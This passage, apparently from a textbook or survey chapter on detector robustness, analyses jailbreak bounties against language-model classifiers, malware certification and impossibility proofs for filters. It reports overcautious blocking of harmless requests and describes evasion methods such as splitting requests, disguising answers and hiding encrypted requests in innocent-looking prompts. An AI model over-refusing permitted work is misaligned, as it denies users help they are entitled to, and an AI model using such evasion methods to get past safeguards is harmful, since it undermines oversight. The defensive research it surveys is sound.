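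Evading a detector can make an attack less effective, and that loss should count too. If spammers can get through only with messages that sell half as much, the filter has halved V, which has the same effect in the break-even model as halving p. Similarly, a language model may give a worse answer to a heavily disguised request.

Criminal markets offer evidence that doesn't depend on test design. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a prominent Russian cybercrime market and studied the economic factors that lead attackers to adopt new attacks on a large scale. If sellers charged more for getting malware past Gmail after Google deployed a defence, and the price stayed high, that would be better evidence of the defence's effect than any count of bytes. Prices can also rise for other reasons, such as growing demand, so it would help to compare the Gmail price with the price of getting past mail providers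 that hadn't changed their defences.

Even a lasting rise in attackers' costs wouldn't show that fewer people were harmed. Criminals who find attachments too expensive may send links instead, or target users of a provider with a weaker scanner, just as card thieves could use American cards in Europe. Google might reasonably count a move to another provider as a success, since its own users would be safer. A government deciding whether to subsidise or require robust detectors would have to look at total losses.

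## The view that a classifier can block a narrow class of severe misuse

Adding up losses makes sense for spam and stolen cards, but not for harms so severe that one success would be a catastrophe. Developers of language models worry especially that someone with no scientific training could use a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. Some think a classifier can block this misuse, largely because it doesn't need to stop every harmful reply.

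### Why developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) make Anthropic's case for this view in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic is the company that develops Claude. They focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and think a language model would help a non-expert significantly only if it met three conditions. Its answers would have to be reliable, because a non-expert can't tell right answers from wrong ones. It would have to help with the vast majority of the questions that come up along the way. And its answers would have to be detailed and specific.

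A universal jailbreak, unlike a trick that extracts one answer, meets all three conditions because it effectively removes the model's safeguards. Sharma and colleagues therefore judge a classifier by whether anyone can find a universal jailbreak, and accept that some harmful replies will get through. Like a security boundary, the classifier then has a stated goal, but that goal is much narrower than stopping every attack.

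An attacker could also look for a separate jailbreak for each question. If ten questions take five hours each, the attacker has all the answers after 50 hours without finding a universal method. Ignoring narrow jailbreaks is therefore safe only if they are slow to find or the provider notices the attempts. The argument also doesn't cover experts. A trained chemist stuck on one step needs only one answer and can probably check it.

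### Written rules, synthetic examples and two filters

Sharma and colleagues start from a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with purifying controlled substances. The permitted categories keep the classifiers from blocking too much harmless content.

A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks. The training data also includes harmless questions from contractors. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples instead of waiting to collect real ones.

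Two fine-tuned language models learn from this material. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier reads the answer while the guarded model is still writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ),

the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given its first k tokens. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software cuts the answer off. Training adds up the classifier's errors at every position, which rewards it for recognising a harmful answer early. Users can read harmless answers as they appear instead of waiting for a final check.

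### The first tests

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the research, reports that 183 active participants worked for a combined total of more than 3,000 hours over two months. None got all ten answers, even at half the detail that an unguarded model would provide. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six.

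The researchers traced one report of apparent success to a bug in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 tokens reach the attacker after the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

The prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical, so Anthropic built a version that was more lenient and used less compute. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time against Claude with the classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased compute use by 23.7%. However, the 4.4% comes from a static evaluation, and the participants who spent 3,000 hours on the prototype never attacked this version.

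In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and that another's method was a borderline case. The other two also got detailed answers to every question, and although their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal, that would probably matter little to someone who wanted to make a weapon.

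Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers after finding a weakness.

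### A probe inside the model

In further tests, attackers got past the original classifiers by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or by having the model disguise its answer. A classifier that sees only the answer may not recognise the disguise. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to evade but cost 50% more to run.

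To reduce the cost, they let a cheaper classifier screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The cheap classifier never refuses anything itself, so its false alarms cost computing time but don't annoy users. In the final system, this first stage is a linear probe. As a language model writes, each layer of its network produces activations, which are numbers that the model uses to work out the next token. The probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

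z = w · ψ + b,

where ψ is the list of activations from all layers, w is the list of learned weights and b is a constant. A higher z means a more suspicious exchange. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe costs almost nothing.

Each label applies to a complete exchange, which complicates training the probe. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same paragraph, and ordinary training would push the probe to score that paragraph halfway between the two. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the score over 16 tokens and give the most weight to the positions with the highest harm scores. The probe can then give the opening a low score and the harmful part a high one. Averaging also prevents one odd word from stopping an answer.

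The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the scores of the probe and the classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers. This is some evidence that detectors using different signals are harder to evade together, although nobody designed those attacks to defeat the combination.

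Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system flagged 0.05% of queries during a month of trial use on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The system adds roughly 1% to the computation required. Participants in a new bounty programme, with prizes of up to $35,000, made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a method that gets answers to at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, but nobody got answers to all eight.

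Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, including their own version of the original design:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost, original = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
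| Two-stage classifiers without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in refusals in this table is smaller than the fall from 0.38% that Anthropic emphasises, because the version of the original design tested here refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system refused slightly more than either of the two systems before it.

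The vulnerability rates also depend on very few discoveries. If the final system were no better than the original design, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The reduction in cost is much better established than the gain in robustness.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on the definition. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in a domain. The high-risk vulnerability yielded answers to at least six of the eight questions, so it seems to qualify. Their headline result uses a stricter standard, which requires answers to all eight.

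### What 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak shows

Suppose that attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is then e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result allows at 95% confidence:

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

With T = 1,700, attackers could still find one universal jailbreak per roughly 570 hours of effort. That is about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person, or a week and a half for a team of ten. That much work would probably deter a curious amateur, but not a well-funded group that badly wanted the answers.

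The true rate could be much lower than this limit. But participants in the public challenge in February 2025 found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the final system had the same rate, testers would have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. Their failure to find one is therefore weak evidence that the final system is harder to break, even ignoring the differences between the two tests.

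A constant rate is also unrealistic because some attackers are far better than others. Many of the 1,700 hours may have come from people with little chance of succeeding. The person who found the high-risk vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it. In the earlier rounds, participants found four methods that got every question answered under the original design, after an average of 27 hours each. The only such method against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

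The clearest reason for caution is the two-stage system without a probe. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on it, nearly three times as many as on the final system, and never found one method that got it to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The 570-hour limit applies only to attackers similar to the bounty participants, and some attackers are better equipped.

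### How much a jailbroken model still knows

Even a successful jailbreak may leave the attacker with a less capable model, because the model has to deal with the way the question is disguised as well as answer it. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%.

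This loss matters most to someone who needs many correct answers and can't check them. Suppose a project requires ten correct answers, and the model gets each one right independently with the probabilities above. It would get all ten right about 5% of the time without a jailbreak, 0.08% of the time under the milder one and 0.001% of the time under the other. This calculation is crude, since the steps of a real project are not exam questions and some mistakes become obvious. But it suggests that a classifier can help a lot merely by forcing attackers to use jailbreaks that make the model less accurate.

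That benefit will shrink as models improve or attackers find disguises that degrade the model's answers less. A model that was still right 90% of the time under a jailbreak would get ten answers in a row right 35% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues are concerned about the large difference between their two jailbreaks because it suggests that attackers can probably find others that preserve more of the model's ability.

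### Comparison with the filters that failed in 2025

An automated search usually needed 21 to 46 queries to get past the filters in *The Attacker Moves Second*, while 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system produced one high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic's classifiers are probably much better, but differences between the tests also explain part of the gap.

The attackers had different goals. A prompt injection only had to cause one unwanted action and could pass as a routine office note. Anthropic's participants needed detailed answers to six or more questions about weapons, and it's harder to disguise such answers while keeping them useful.

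The automated search had access to the filter's confidence scores, while Anthropic's participants apparently saw only the model's replies and refusals. Anthropic did give them sample questions and grading criteria.

Most of the broken filters were small language models. Anthropic's second stage is a fine-tuned version of Haiku 4.5, and its probe reads the activations of Sonnet 4.5. An attacker without those models' parameters can't easily build a close substitute. A company couldn't copy this design if it can't afford to run such models, or if it uses another company's model without access to its activations.

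Attackers in Anthropic's test had an advantage they might not have against a live service, which could close their accounts after repeated refusals. The test counted queries only from participants whom the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, so participants could evidently continue after many refusals.

*The Attacker Moves Second* aimed to break other people's defences, whereas Anthropic tested its own. Anthropic chose the questions, graded the answers and decided what counted as a universal jailbreak. It also paid outsiders to attack its defences and published some results that weakened its case, including the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found. But a company that wants to release a product has less reason than an independent team to keep looking for flaws after a test goes well.

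### What outside testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two models released six months apart. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other for certain kinds of request. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours between model generations. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that jailbreaking one model for a narrow set of biological misuse requests took about five hours.

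UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a classifier can stop every universal jailbreak, even in a narrow domain. Several hours is also far less than 570 hours, though the figures come from different systems and from people who break safeguards professionally. Once someone has automated a search, hours of human effort no longer measure its difficulty well, and a developer needs to know how many queries the search takes and whether the service would detect them.

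But the large increase in effort is good evidence that developers can make jailbreaks much harder to find. Transformer quotes the institute as attributing differences in robustness mainly to the effort and money a company puts into its defences. *State of Jailbreaks* likewise credits targeted investment, including separate classifiers, rather than more capable models. So a company can't count on its safeguards improving just because it releases a more capable model.

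### Cybersecurity requests look alike

Classifiers are suited to blocking detailed instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, partly because few people have an honest reason to ask for such instructions. In cybersecurity, by contrast, an engineer protecting a program and an intruder attacking it may send a language model the same request to find flaws. If one in 200 people who send that request is an attacker, blocking it turns away 199 honest people for each attacker. Better training can't improve that ratio if the classifier receives only the text of the request.

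The case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks is also weaker for exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. An attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, whereas a novice can't easily tell whether instructions for making a toxin are correct. The attacker can therefore tolerate many wrong answers and may need only one correct answer.

Anthropic relied heavily on cyber classifiers when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because it can find and exploit software flaws. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

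Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin". The company's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate users.

The day after the release, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The question later got a normal answer. Anthropic said that such switches occurred in under 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, that figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper bound on the total disruption, not a false positive rate. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries that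 the CBRN classifiers flagged on Sonnet 4.5, because one session can contain many queries. Even so, Fable 5's users were probably much more likely than Sonnet 4.5's to notice the classifiers.

The strictness seems to have increased resistance to attack somewhat. An external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, which by the same formula is consistent with a rate of up to one per roughly 330 hours. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic also said that the US government, the UK institute and other outside organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the models before release without finding a universal jailbreak.

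### The Amazon report and its aftermath

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

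Anthropic considered this a minor jailbreak because much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and because the technique did not unlock the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. If Anthropic was right, the classifiers worked as designed. But the government still acted on a single report, despite Anthropic's distinction between minor and universal jailbreaks.

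Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Like Cylance's patch, the new classifier addressed a known technique, so the 99% figure doesn't show how well it would block a new one. Anthropic says that US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

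Anthropic also acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру. «Восставшая из пепла» Claude Fable 5 разочаровала пользователей* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that programmers were complaining about this by 4 July. Anthropic has promised to reduce the false positives, but Fable 5 returned from its suspension with stricter cyber filters than it had at launch.

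Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many offensive tasks it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first. A shared scale might prevent another abrupt suspension if governments accept the companies' scores.

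### Selecting users instead of requests

OpenAI relies more on vetting the people who want to use its models for security work. Its Daybreak programme has two levels, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders access to general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red offers models specially trained for tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and makes them attest that their work is legitimate.

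OpenAI tested how often its models completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

For these requests, approval for Daybreak Blue made almost no difference. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that even the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber failed to complete more than 40% of them, and that security researchers complained to OpenAI of "persistent refusals". OpenAI intends a low completion rate with standard safeguards, since it can't tell whether an anonymous user is an attacker. The figures come from OpenAI's own evaluation and don't measure how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

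In September 2026, OpenAI used vetting and blocking when it released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The company had concluded that Astra could find and exploit previously unknown flaws without human help. It first gave the model to business users in Daybreak and planned a version with additional cyber guardrails for paying ChatGPT users. Both versions blocked the most advanced cyber capabilities, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*.

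OpenAI now offers its strongest cyber abilities in a separate model, GPT‑6 Cyber, which it announced on 5 November. The model is trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within the scope that researchers set. Only a limited number of Daybreak Red customers can use it at first, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which summarises reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch. OpenAI says GPT‑6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. Customers must meet additional identity and account-security requirements, and OpenAI monitors high-risk requests more closely.

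Vetting gives OpenAI information that a classifier can't get from the text of a request. It also makes approved accounts a target for theft, because they have abilities that the public version blocks. And it excludes many honest people. Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the guardrails from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The size of that disadvantage depends on how far those models lag behind OpenAI's, since an attacker who finds one good enough for the job can avoid OpenAI's classifiers and identity checks.

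## Whether a detector's robustness can be proved

Bug bounties and outside tests show only whether particular people got past a detector in the time they had. A proof could also cover attackers who haven't tried yet. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter a detector's decision on a given input. A(z) is the set of all versions of a harmful file z that an attacker can make and that still do the harm. If certificates covered all of A(z) for every harmful file z that a detector catches, attackers would gain nothing by disguising those files, and the worst-case detection rate would equal the static rate.

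Researchers have built malware detectors with certificates, but each certificate covers only some of the changes in A(z). Others have proved that certain perfect or efficient detectors can't exist, under assumptions that real systems often don't meet.

### Monotone classifiers

Malware authors often disguise a program by adding harmless-looking content, because removing code may break it. A monotone classifier defeats this trick, since adding content can never lower its score. Suppose a simple detector for Android apps adds up a weight for each feature and flags any app that scores 4 or more:

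| Feature | Ordinary weight | Monotone weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | +3 | +3 |
| Reads the contact list | +2 | +2 |
| Contains a common payment library | −2 | 0 |
| Has a help page | −1 | 0 |

A malicious app with the first two features scores 5 under either set of weights. If its author adds the payment library and a help page, the ordinary score falls to 2 and the app gets through, while the monotone score stays at 5. But a genuine messaging app with all four features also scores 5 on the monotone detector, which therefore blocks it. Raising the threshold to 6 would let both apps through.

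Inigo Incer, David Wagner and colleagues built a monotone malware classifier in 2018. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that monotonicity lowered its detection rate by about 13%. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) gives its detection rate as 62% on more than 1.1 million programs.

Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce this cost with a detector called MalSets. It uses a general text-embedding model to turn each feature of an app, such as a permission or a web address, into a list of numbers. A small neural network converts each list into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the highest value among all the app's features. If S is the set of features and φⱼ(s) is the j-th value for feature s, the score is

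f(S) = w₁ · max φ₁(s) + … + w₂₀₀ · max φ₂₀₀(s) + b,

where each maximum is over all s in S and no weight wⱼ is negative. A new feature can raise a maximum but can't lower one, so it can't lower the score. Most older detectors add the features' contributions together, which lets harmless features cancel out malicious ones.

MalSets can also use features that were absent from its training data. A detector with a fixed list of features ignores these, and 85% of the distinct features in the test period had not appeared in the training year. A short list also makes malware harder to tell from genuine apps. With a list of 10,000 features, 32% of the malware was in roughly the position of the example above, where a harmless app has every feature that the malware has. This fell to 3% when the detector could read all features.

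The test used 224,965 apps from Google Play. Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on apps from 2021 and updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps. They measured its performance from July 2022 to December 2024 by the F1 score, a kind of average of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are real. They simulated attackers who could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. The strongest attacker knew the whole model.

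| Detector | F1 score with no attack | Detected malware that then evaded the strongest attack's target |
|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% |
| Same design without the monotone constraint | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| Monotone decision trees, based on the 2018 work | 23.9% | 0% |
| Ordinary decision trees | 38.1% | 100% |

MalSets did as well as the ordinary decision trees and much better than the earlier monotone ones, but the constraint lowered its F1 score by about a fifth. At 38.4%, it missed most of the malware, or most of its alarms were false, or both. The task was hard for every detector, but attackers don't need to evade a detector that already misses their malware. The zeros in the table cover only malware that the detector had caught before the attack.

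Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, show that monotone classifiers are more general than they look. Suppose an attacker can turn program P into program P′. A detector is robust to this change if

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ,

so that a flagged program stays flagged. This holds if the attacker's changes can only raise the features and higher features can only raise the score. Gimenez and colleagues argue that, conversely, any robust detector can take the form of a monotone one if its designers recode the features suitably. For example, an attacker may replace one command for opening files with an equivalent one, which lowers the count of the first command and raises the count of the second. A feature that counts both together doesn't change.

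The proof constructs the recoding from an existing robust detector, so it doesn't help anyone find such a detector. Gimenez and colleagues therefore also built a system that learns the recoding from examples of attacks, but they don't claim it is provably robust to changes missing from those examples.

### Verified PDF classifiers

A PDF file is organised as a tree of objects. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* describes a neural network trained to keep its classification of a file when an attacker inserts or deletes a branch of this tree. Adversarial training, which Google's researchers tried on Gmail's file-type model, uses only the attacks that a search finds. Verified training instead calculates bounds on the score that hold for every permitted edit. If the lower bound for a malicious file is above the threshold, no permitted edit can make the file pass. Because this bound may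 be lower than any score an edit can produce, the method may fail to certify some files that no permitted edit could make pass.

The researchers verified that the detector's verdicts were correct for 99.68% of test files against insertions and 85.28% against deletions. Its false positive rate was 0.56%, compared with 0.07% for an ordinary network. For a mail provider that handles a million harmless PDFs a day, that would mean 5,600 false alarms a day instead of 700. The increase is much smaller than the one Evans's team saw when they retrained Hidost on evasive PDFs, but the resulting rate is still well above the 0.1% that many malware detection tasks need.

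### Certificates from a majority vote

Some detectors read a file's raw bytes and have no list of features to constrain. For these, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, obtain certificates by randomly deleting most of the file. Their method works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the file, and delete each byte of each copy with probability p, for example 99.5%.
2. Run a classifier, trained on files shortened in this way, on every copy.
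3. Flag the file if most copies get the verdict "malicious".

Suppose that an attacker overwrites r bytes. A copy from which all r bytes have been deleted is the same as it would have been without the attack. The chance of this is pʳ, which for 137 bytes and p = 0.995 is 50.3%. Even if every other copy now votes "harmless", the original verdict can survive if the vote was nearly unanimous before the attack. More precisely, if a share μ of the copies originally voted "malicious", the share after the attack is at least

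μ − 1 + pʳ.

The verdict is safe as long as the lower bound on its share of the vote is at least one half. Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for any mix of r insertions, deletions and substitutions, a count known as edit distance. If 90% of the copies vote "malicious", for example, the certificate covers 101 edits. A unanimous vote covers 138, however long the file is.

To certify more edits, the defender has to delete more of each copy, which eventually leaves the classifier with too little to read. These are some of the results for MalConv, the neural network for Windows programs described earlier, on a collection of files from public sources:

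| Bytes deleted from each copy | Accuracy with no attack | Median number of edits certified |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | – |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

Even when the classifier saw only half a percent of a file, the detector gave the right verdict on 91% of test files and could certify that verdict against at least 128 edits. It did worse on a second collection, from VirusTotal, where deleting 99% of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9% and the median certificate covered only 68 edits. Each certificate also takes on the order of a thousand runs of the classifier, and has a small chance of being wrong because the software estimates μ from a sample of copies.

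An attacker has little reason to make a harmless file look malicious, so Huang and colleagues adjusted the voting threshold to make malicious verdicts harder to overturn. This raised the median for malicious files to as many as 582 edits with no loss of accuracy.

### What a certificate leaves out

For a 10-kilobyte file, a certificate of 128 edits covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ files. Nobody could test them all, so testing can't replace the proof. Huang and colleagues also found that 83% of the matches in a widely used set of hand-written malware rules were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes. An attacker could probably evade most of those rules with changes that the certificate covers.

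But 137 bytes was only about 0.06% of a typical file in the test, and an attacker has no particular reason to stop there. When Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, four produced files far outside the certified distance. The voting detector still had the lowest attack success rate for four of the six attacks, so the method seems to help even against attacks the proof doesn't cover. That evidence is experimental, though, and a new attack could overturn it.

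Limits on the size of a change make more sense for pictures than for malware. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a fake bank email with an altered logo. The logo has to fool a spam filter but still look genuine to the victim, so the alteration has to be small. Malware authors don't need to keep their changes small, as the Gmail study illustrated.

A monotone classifier's certificate holds however much an attacker adds, which makes it more relevant to malware. But it doesn't cover attackers who remove suspicious features or hide them by encrypting code. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can do both but leave both out of their study. Gimenez and colleagues point out that removing certain features requires the malware's source code, which criminals who rent malware may not have. A monotone detector might therefore be more useful against those criminals than against the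 people who write it.

### Why perfect virus detection is impossible

The best-known negative result is older than learned detectors. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects others. If such a detector, D, existed, someone could write a program P that runs D on P, does nothing if D reports that P is a virus, and infects other programs if D reports that P is harmless. D is wrong about P in both cases, so D can't exist.

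The proof assumes that D always finishes and must be right about every program, including one written to contradict it. It doesn't show that a detector must miss any particular virus already in circulation or make mistakes often. A scanner could also flag every program that contains a copy of the scanner, and few honest users would be affected.

Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar proofs for other problems, such as detecting malware that acts only when triggered. In *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, David Chess and Steve White strengthened Cohen's result by describing viruses that no algorithm can detect, even under a somewhat looser definition of detection. They added that this has little immediate effect on virus detection in practice.

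Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, apply the same kind of reasoning to filters on language models. They assume that the model can produce any finite text. Under this assumption, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text is forbidden. An algorithm can check a text against a list of banned phrases, but generally none can always decide whether a program would do harm when run, so every filter for harmful programs makes infinitely many mistakes.

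Infinitely many mistakes can still be a tiny share of all outputs. Amer and colleagues state that their theorem sets no minimum above zero for the average error rate. The problem also disappears in principle if outputs have a maximum length, because a table could then list the right answer for each of the finitely many outputs. Nobody could compile such a table for texts of any useful length, so a practical filter would still make mistakes, but not because of Cohen's argument. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no guardrails can robustly enforce a policy on prompts. An argument this general probably doesn't help a buyer choose between two filters either.

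These results mean that, for many broad policies, no one can honestly promise perfect filtering. Amer and colleagues recommend that such a policy specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use of the system and the kind of attacker the system must withstand.

### Detecting altered pictures is nearly as hard as classifying them

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that flagging slightly altered pictures, as the image detectors broken in 2017 tried to do, is almost as hard as classifying them correctly. Researchers had generally expected it to be easier. In his paper, a detector is an image classifier that may reject a picture instead of labelling it. It is robust at distance ε if it labels the original picture correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within distance ε.

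Tramèr converts any such detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. The classifier first runs the detector on the input picture x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all pictures within distance ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives that picture.

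Suppose an attacker made x̂ by moving an original picture x by at most ε/2. The search will find at least one acceptable picture, because x itself is close enough. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, and therefore at most ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance, so it correctly labels any such picture it accepts.

The search would take far too long to run on a real neural network, so the construction is not a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether published claims are plausible. One detector was reported to achieve 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9, which implies a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier reached only 30% at that distance. Of the 14 defences he examined, 12 implied a similar advance in robust classification, which their designers had never claimed. Many of the designers had tested their detectors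 only on fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

Tramèr can't rule out the objection that a slow classifier might be much more robust than a fast one, but he sees little evidence for it, because a lack of training data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. Certified results also fit his theorem closely. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

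The theorem doesn't show that robust detection is impossible. It also doesn't carry over directly to malware scanners, because it requires a true distance, which is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. An attacker who can only add code to a program can get from x to x̂ but not back, so a monotone malware detector doesn't imply a breakthrough of this kind.

### Prompts that a fast filter can't recognise

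Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to prove a limit on filters that have to run quickly. Their main tool is a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In one well-known version, the solver has to calculate

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

where n is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to square a number t times in a row, and extra processors don't help.

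The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only someone who has solved a puzzle can read it. The encrypted request looks like a string of random bits. A program that writes innocent prompts needs random bits to choose among plausible next words, and the attacker gives it the encrypted request instead. A language model built for the purpose works out from the resulting prompt which bits were used, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

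The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- time-lock puzzles are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe;
- the filter runs much faster than the model;
- the filter doesn't have full access to the model's parameters and design;
- innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the encrypted request, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them;
- the model carries out the decoding.

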